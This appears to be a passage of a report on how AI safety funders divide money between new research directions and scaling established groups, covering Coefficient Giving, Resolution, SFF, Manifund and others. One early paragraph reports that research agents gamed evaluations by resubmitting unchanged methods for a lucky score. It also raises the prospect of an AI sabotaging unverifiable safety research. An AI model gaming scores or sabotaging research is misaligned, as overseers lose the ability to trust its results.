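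Nesov's readers also disagreed about who would control the labour. One expected AI companies to keep most computing power for their own projects and never give any to research directions their leaders don't respect, and so advised researchers to work on their credibility. Another replied that at least one company would probably keep selling access to nearly the best models. So far the second reader has been right, at least for measurable problems, since the agents in Chen and colleagues' main experiments ran on a model that outsiders can pay to use. But a third reader noted that if progress accelerates, being 90 days behind the companies' internal models could become an enormous difference in ability.

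AI systems that do research may also be untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues caught AI agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. These agents weren't trying hard to hide it. An AI that wanted to sabotage safety research could do so most easily where people can't check the results, and those are the areas where Nesov most wants help from AI.

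### What a grant should leave behind

A grant made with a handover in mind should leave material that an AI can use and that people can use to check the AI. Lee and colleagues' task specifications are a good model. Each one describes:

- the next step, and the knowledge needed to pursue it
- what must stay fixed so that results remain comparable
- what the agent may change
- what counts as success
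- which files the agent must hand in, and how it must record its work
- the computing power available

An AI drafted these specifications from the scientists' answers, and the scientists made 112 edits, or about seven per problem.

The success conditions are probably the hardest part for a young theory. If researchers can't say what result would make them abandon a direction, that direction isn't ready to hand over. They should also record what they have tried and why it failed, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents were poor at distinguishing a bad idea from a bad test of a good one. Another of Nesov's readers thought the most useful things to produce before AI help arrives are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. This resembles the guidance on methods and verification that Segerie preferred, so people on both sides could support the same grant.

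Datasets of expert judgment are another candidate. Researchers spent about 90 hours scoring proposals for *TASTE*, or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, that comes to $13,500. A dataset ten times as large would cost $135,000, which many funders could afford, but it would take 900 hours of experienced researchers' time.

Such grants have precedents. In 2022, *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* invited people to write down research tasks for future models, each with 2 to 20 examples of an input and an ideal output. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes problem statements for outside researchers. In one, it requests benchmarks of tasks with no uniquely verifiable answer, such as giving research advice.

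Writing up what people already know also takes much less time than finishing the research, which weakens Segerie's objection about opportunity cost. Suppose a programme needs another 40 months of a researcher's time, and describing it well enough for an AI to continue takes two months. If the description is worth a tenth of the finished programme, writing it produces twice as much value per month as finishing the programme. This argument barely applies to a theoretical programme that nobody has started, because researchers might need years before they had anything worth writing up.

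## What safety funders did as their timelines shortened

According to the calculations so far, a funder should explore less when it has fewer funding rounds left and more when its budget grows. Since 2024, both changes have happened at Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (such as recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, about six times the 2024 figure, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

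The funder kept funding new organisations while it expanded several established groups. It made its largest ever AI safety grant to an organisation that had barely started, and it launched a public search for founders. It is harder to tell how much of this is exploration, since a new organisation may not necessarily pursue a new direction.

### Why the money grew

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for moving quickly. First, many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking has also shifted toward shorter timelines. Second, it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Since organisations need time to hire and plan, it thinks a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

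The two reasons assume different timelines. If 2027 is the last useful year, an organisation that becomes ready for new donors in 2028 is too late, so preparing for donors makes sense only for a funder that gives real weight to later deadlines. The same official thinks most of the work would be worth doing even on long timelines.

The new donors could be very rich. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every cause and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. If 1% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, and a successful trial could redirect some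 of that.

Some of the growth in AI safety funding would probably have happened on long timelines too, because Coefficient Giving is doing much the same in global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the large increase in commitments mainly to money expected from other donors. Coefficient Giving is also seeding funds for global health and wellbeing. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, invites people to start or enlarge such funds, and plans at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10 million and at least three larger ones.

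Budgets and timelines may also move together because donors' wealth depends on AI. Austin Chen, who founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, suspects that established safety donors already have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, rapid AI progress both makes these donors richer and shortens their timelines, and observers can't separate the two effects by looking at their grants. A crash in AI companies' value would do the reverse. One commenter on Chen's questions thought the lost money might matter little, because funding would be much less valuable in that world. But a crash that came with slower progress would also lengthen the horizon, and exploration is most valuable when the horizon is long.

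Claire Zabel leads the Short Timelines Special Projects team at Coefficient Giving. According to the funder's staff profile *Claire Zabel*, the team finds and carries out new initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon. The funder's other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across timelines. The argument for proven work implies that a short-timelines team should expand existing projects, so this team's focus on new ones is some evidence that the people closest to these decisions reject the argument. But the profile doesn't name any of the initiatives, and they could include quick projects of a familiar kind, such as a series of briefings for officials.

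The funders' choices show what they believe, but it is too early to tell whether those beliefs are correct, because the grants made in 2026 have had only months to produce results.

### Larger budgets for established groups

Redwood Research, which did much of the early work on AI control and whose chief scientist is Ryan Greenblatt, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. That makes its yearly funding from Coefficient at least 2.7 times what it was. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, mostly to expand its data and benchmarks, and adding new work on the economics of AI. Another established group, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, secured commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over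 $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Part of the $70 million may well pay for untried research directions, since Coefficient Giving praises Redwood for pioneering new research agendas. These scaling grants may therefore fit the argument for proven work less closely than they first appear to. An experienced team can start testing a new direction without first spending months on hiring and setup.

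The length of the grants also suggests how much time the funder thinks is left. A funder that was sure 2027 was the last useful year would have little reason to commit money for two or three years, although a long commitment also makes it easier for a group to hire.

### New organisations and what they do

The largest new organisation is Resolution, which Coefficient Giving is supporting with $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

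Most of Resolution's founders and ideas come from existing AI safety work. Resolution combines researchers from UK AISI's Alignment Team with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. It is also interested in debate between AI systems, an idea proposed in 2018. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had already invited proposals in 21 research areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). These included debate, the theory of how models learn and the estimation of rare failures, all of which interest Resolution.

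An old idea still counts as a new direction if its value is unknown. Resolution concedes that no theory nonprofit has yet changed how developers train leading models, and that all of its own bets could fail. The grant therefore pays for a very large expansion of unproven work, whereas in the earlier examples a funder ran a modest trial first and committed large sums only if it succeeded.

Resolution justifies its size mainly by short timelines. If superintelligence arrives in, say, three years, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will have only six chances to build on each other's work, while colleagues who meet every week will have about 150. Resolution hopes to fit more rounds of learning into the same number of years. It also plans to have AI do much of the theoretical work, which is the newest part of its plan and only recently became possible.

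The drawback is that Resolution's bets become less independent, because the same leaders oversee all of them. It will give its research directors a lot of autonomy to limit this. Resolution also admits that it may take experienced researchers away from smaller groups, and it doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need much mentoring.

Whether $160 million is too much for a trial depends on its chance of success. In the earlier example, a trial with a 5% chance was worthwhile only if success would redirect at least 18 times the trial's cost, or $2.9 billion in this case. With a 20% chance, the multiple falls to 3, or $480 million, about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. The conditions on the final $52 million would do little to stop an unsuccessful trial, since a group can hire very well and still find nothing. But hiring is much easier to judge within a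 year or two than alignment theory is.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute looks more like an ordinary first trial. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models. It aims to find reusable ways to quantify AI's risks. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million. Here even the 5% case requires only $180 million of later funding. The first semester should show whether good mathematicians take up safety problems, though learning whether their methods help will take longer.

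Coefficient Giving began Project Tailwind, its search for founders, on September 9. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has bodies that investigate accidents, and medicine, which has bodies that regulate trials. Besides the public call, the project has talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists three grant sizes: $200,000 to $2 million, $2 million to $20 million, and $20 million to more than $200 million.

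Funders will learn more from some of the resulting organisations than from others. In a hiring post from May, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker listed projects that somebody should start, including a trustworthy scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors and technology for verifying agreements about AI. Another auditor would be a new organisation doing a familiar job, while verification technology is closer to a new direction because it is much less clear what will work.

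Coefficient Giving's September post named four large grants, to Redwood, Epoch AI, Resolution and Tsimerman's institute, totalling about $308 million. New organisations received $170 million of that, or 55%, but the figure falls to $10 million, or 3%, if Resolution is treated as a merger and enlargement of existing teams. Whether these grants mainly seed new organisations or scale existing ones therefore depends on how Resolution is classified. Coefficient Giving chose which grants to publicise, and these four make up less than a third of the year's expected total.

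The funder has more clearly changed how it treats new organisations. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and warned that new research institutes would face more checks and a higher bar. Less than two years later, it was paying people to introduce it to founders. There is less evidence that its attitude to new directions has changed. The 2025 call also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and the three largest of the four grants went to people whose work the funder already knew.

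### Why staff time is scarcer than money

According to the hiring post, Coefficient Giving makes grants in response to applications, renews and enlarges old grants, and creates new grantees to fill gaps its staff have identified. As its timelines shortened, it moved staff towards creating grantees, partly because nobody had sent good applications for many of the gaps. It closed an open call for proposals to free enough staff time.

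Creating an organisation takes much more staff time per dollar than funding an applicant. An application comes with a plan and a team, and when a grant is up for renewal, staff also know what the team has done before. To create an organisation, staff have to work out which gap matters most, sketch a project that would fill it, persuade a suitable founder to take it on, and help the founder get started.

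The post predicted that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. When staff are this scarce, a funder should compare grants by how much good they do per month of staff time. Suppose a grantmaker can move $30 million a year through renewals but only $10 million through new organisations. If unspent money were worthless, the new organisations would have to do three times as much good per dollar as the renewals. If the unspent $20 million kept half its value because somebody could grant it next year, the required multiple would fall to two. As a deadline approaches, money left for next year loses value, so the multiple rises back towards three. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for seeding new organisations when staff are scarce, even if a new organisation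 could get results as quickly as an old one.

One commenter, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), didn't see why any money had to sit idle and named five groups that could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. SFF hires people from the field for a month or two, and they direct millions to groups like these that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too.

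The grantmaker replied that a good group can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want other funders so that it doesn't depend on one. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. It may have only recently become able to use more, or it may be waiting because nobody has had time to look at it. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the last year.

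The point about the bar answers premise 3 of the argument for proven work. The groups may be excellent, but if the next $10 million does less good than the last, they can't absorb money at similar value. The queue is harder to defend. The grantmaker expected new hires' time to go mostly into strategy and creating grantees, so some groups with a good record would keep waiting while the funder did more seeding. The argument for proven work recommends the opposite, but the funder's choice could still be right if, for example, creating a missing auditor would do more good than giving an existing one a larger budget.

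Coefficient Giving has since sped up its decisions. In the 2025 call, it aimed to decide within about two months. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Saving six weeks on a decision would be nearly half the length of a three-month project but only 4% of a three-year one, so faster approval mainly helps short projects. Fewer checks also make it easier to fund something harmful. One reader of the hiring post thought the funder's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted the funder to publicly examine what had gone wrong.

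### Smaller and faster funders

Smaller funders make far more grants per dollar. The table uses Manifund's figures, some of which are estimates. The amount for Coefficient Giving comes from its public grant lists, which cover a somewhat different set of work than its own $351 million total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M | $1B |
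| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $400,000 | $64M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $42,000 | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $60,000 | $4M (with its successor) |

In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended 115 grants totalling $63 million, more than twice the top of its own estimate. It also has a faster channel, in which about 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. These budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started. Grants in the main round also grew, averaging about $550,000, up from about $390,000 the year before.

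By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund made fewer grants. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 each, often to individuals or new projects. It recorded only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. A major source of first grants therefore shrank as timelines shortened, for reasons that apparently had little to do with timelines. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had not published any grants by November.

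BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has taken over some of this work. By November 1 it had given away $9.15 million, less than 6% of the size of the grant to Resolution. It made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, nearly all of them in 2026. Its Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000, and applicants wait five days on average for a decision. In September, Coefficient Giving handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, which leaves Coefficient's staff more time for large grants.

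Small, fast grants are not always exploration in this report's sense. Many of BlueDot's and Manifund's grants pay for travel, events or a few months of somebody's salary, and the funder learns mostly about that person. Manifund's regrantors are selected individuals who give away money on their own judgment. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, they gave about $2 million in the 2025 cycle, and more than a third of it went to four existing groups. A programme started by Leo Gao comes closer to pure exploration. Manifund describes it as offering $10,000 grants for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and it had made ten by mid-2026.

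Manifund's best example of a successful small grant is Timaeus. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, its first funding, and three years later it became part of Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calculates that if the grant had been an investor's stake, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than everything Manifund's regrantors had given away until then. The figure measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, so it is evidence that a larger funder liked the group. Nobody yet knows whether its research makes AI safer, and Manifund picked this example from more than 300 grants because it turned out well.

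The time a group takes to grow matters more to a funder with a short timeline. Timaeus took almost three years to go from its first small grant to very large funding. At that pace, a group that gets its first grant in early 2027 would reach the same point around the end of 2029, little more than a year before Greenblatt's median date for automated research.

Good small projects can also go unfunded even after someone has assessed them. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of funding opportunities, large funders are best suited to larger grants and repeat grantees, which leaves out many small or early projects. When grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in July, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money. If all 33 were among the 91, funding the other 58 at the same average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million,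 or less than 0.2% of Coefficient Giving's expected budget for the year.

Governments fund new work too. UK AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The fund holds more than £27 million, or about £450,000 per project if the first round uses all of it. Some of the money is private, including $7.5 million that OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Because the Alignment Project supports so many projects across different disciplines at once, it is probably the nearest real equivalent to the parallel trials described earlier. Several of Resolution's founders came from the team that ran it, and they have moved from running many modest trials to running a few expensive ones.

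The best measure of seeding would be the share of each funder's money that goes to first-time grantees. Manifund's comparison doesn't include that share, but researchers could estimate it from Manifund's database of grants. *Announcing Trace* describes the database as covering $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants since 2003, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. The estimate would be rough because, as Manifund warns, AI assigned most of the cause labels and Manifund guessed the totals for some funders that don't report their donations.

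### How much depends on one funder

Most of the seven hundred funders are tiny, so the range of opinions guiding the money is narrower than one might expect from their number. Based on the figures in Manifund's comparison, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025. Based on its estimates for 2026, that share will fall to about 54%, partly because the estimates include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. In June, the Foundation had said only that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. Both percentages are approximate because the list counts some money twice and lacks a 2025 figure for at least one funder.

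Some grantees depend on Coefficient Giving even more. According to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Coefficient Giving has provided 89% of the roughly $26 million Tarbell has raised. A group in that position has good reason to look for other donors even if its main funder is willing to pay for everything.

The second opinion that other funders provide is also not fully independent of Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is funding about 46% of SFF's 2026 main round, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is funding the rest. SFF's recommenders make their own choices, so they can still use Moskovitz's money to support different ideas. But most of the change since 2024 reflects the judgment of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, which had 43 people by Manifund's count. If those teams reject a new direction, the people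 behind it have few other places to ask for tens of millions of dollars.
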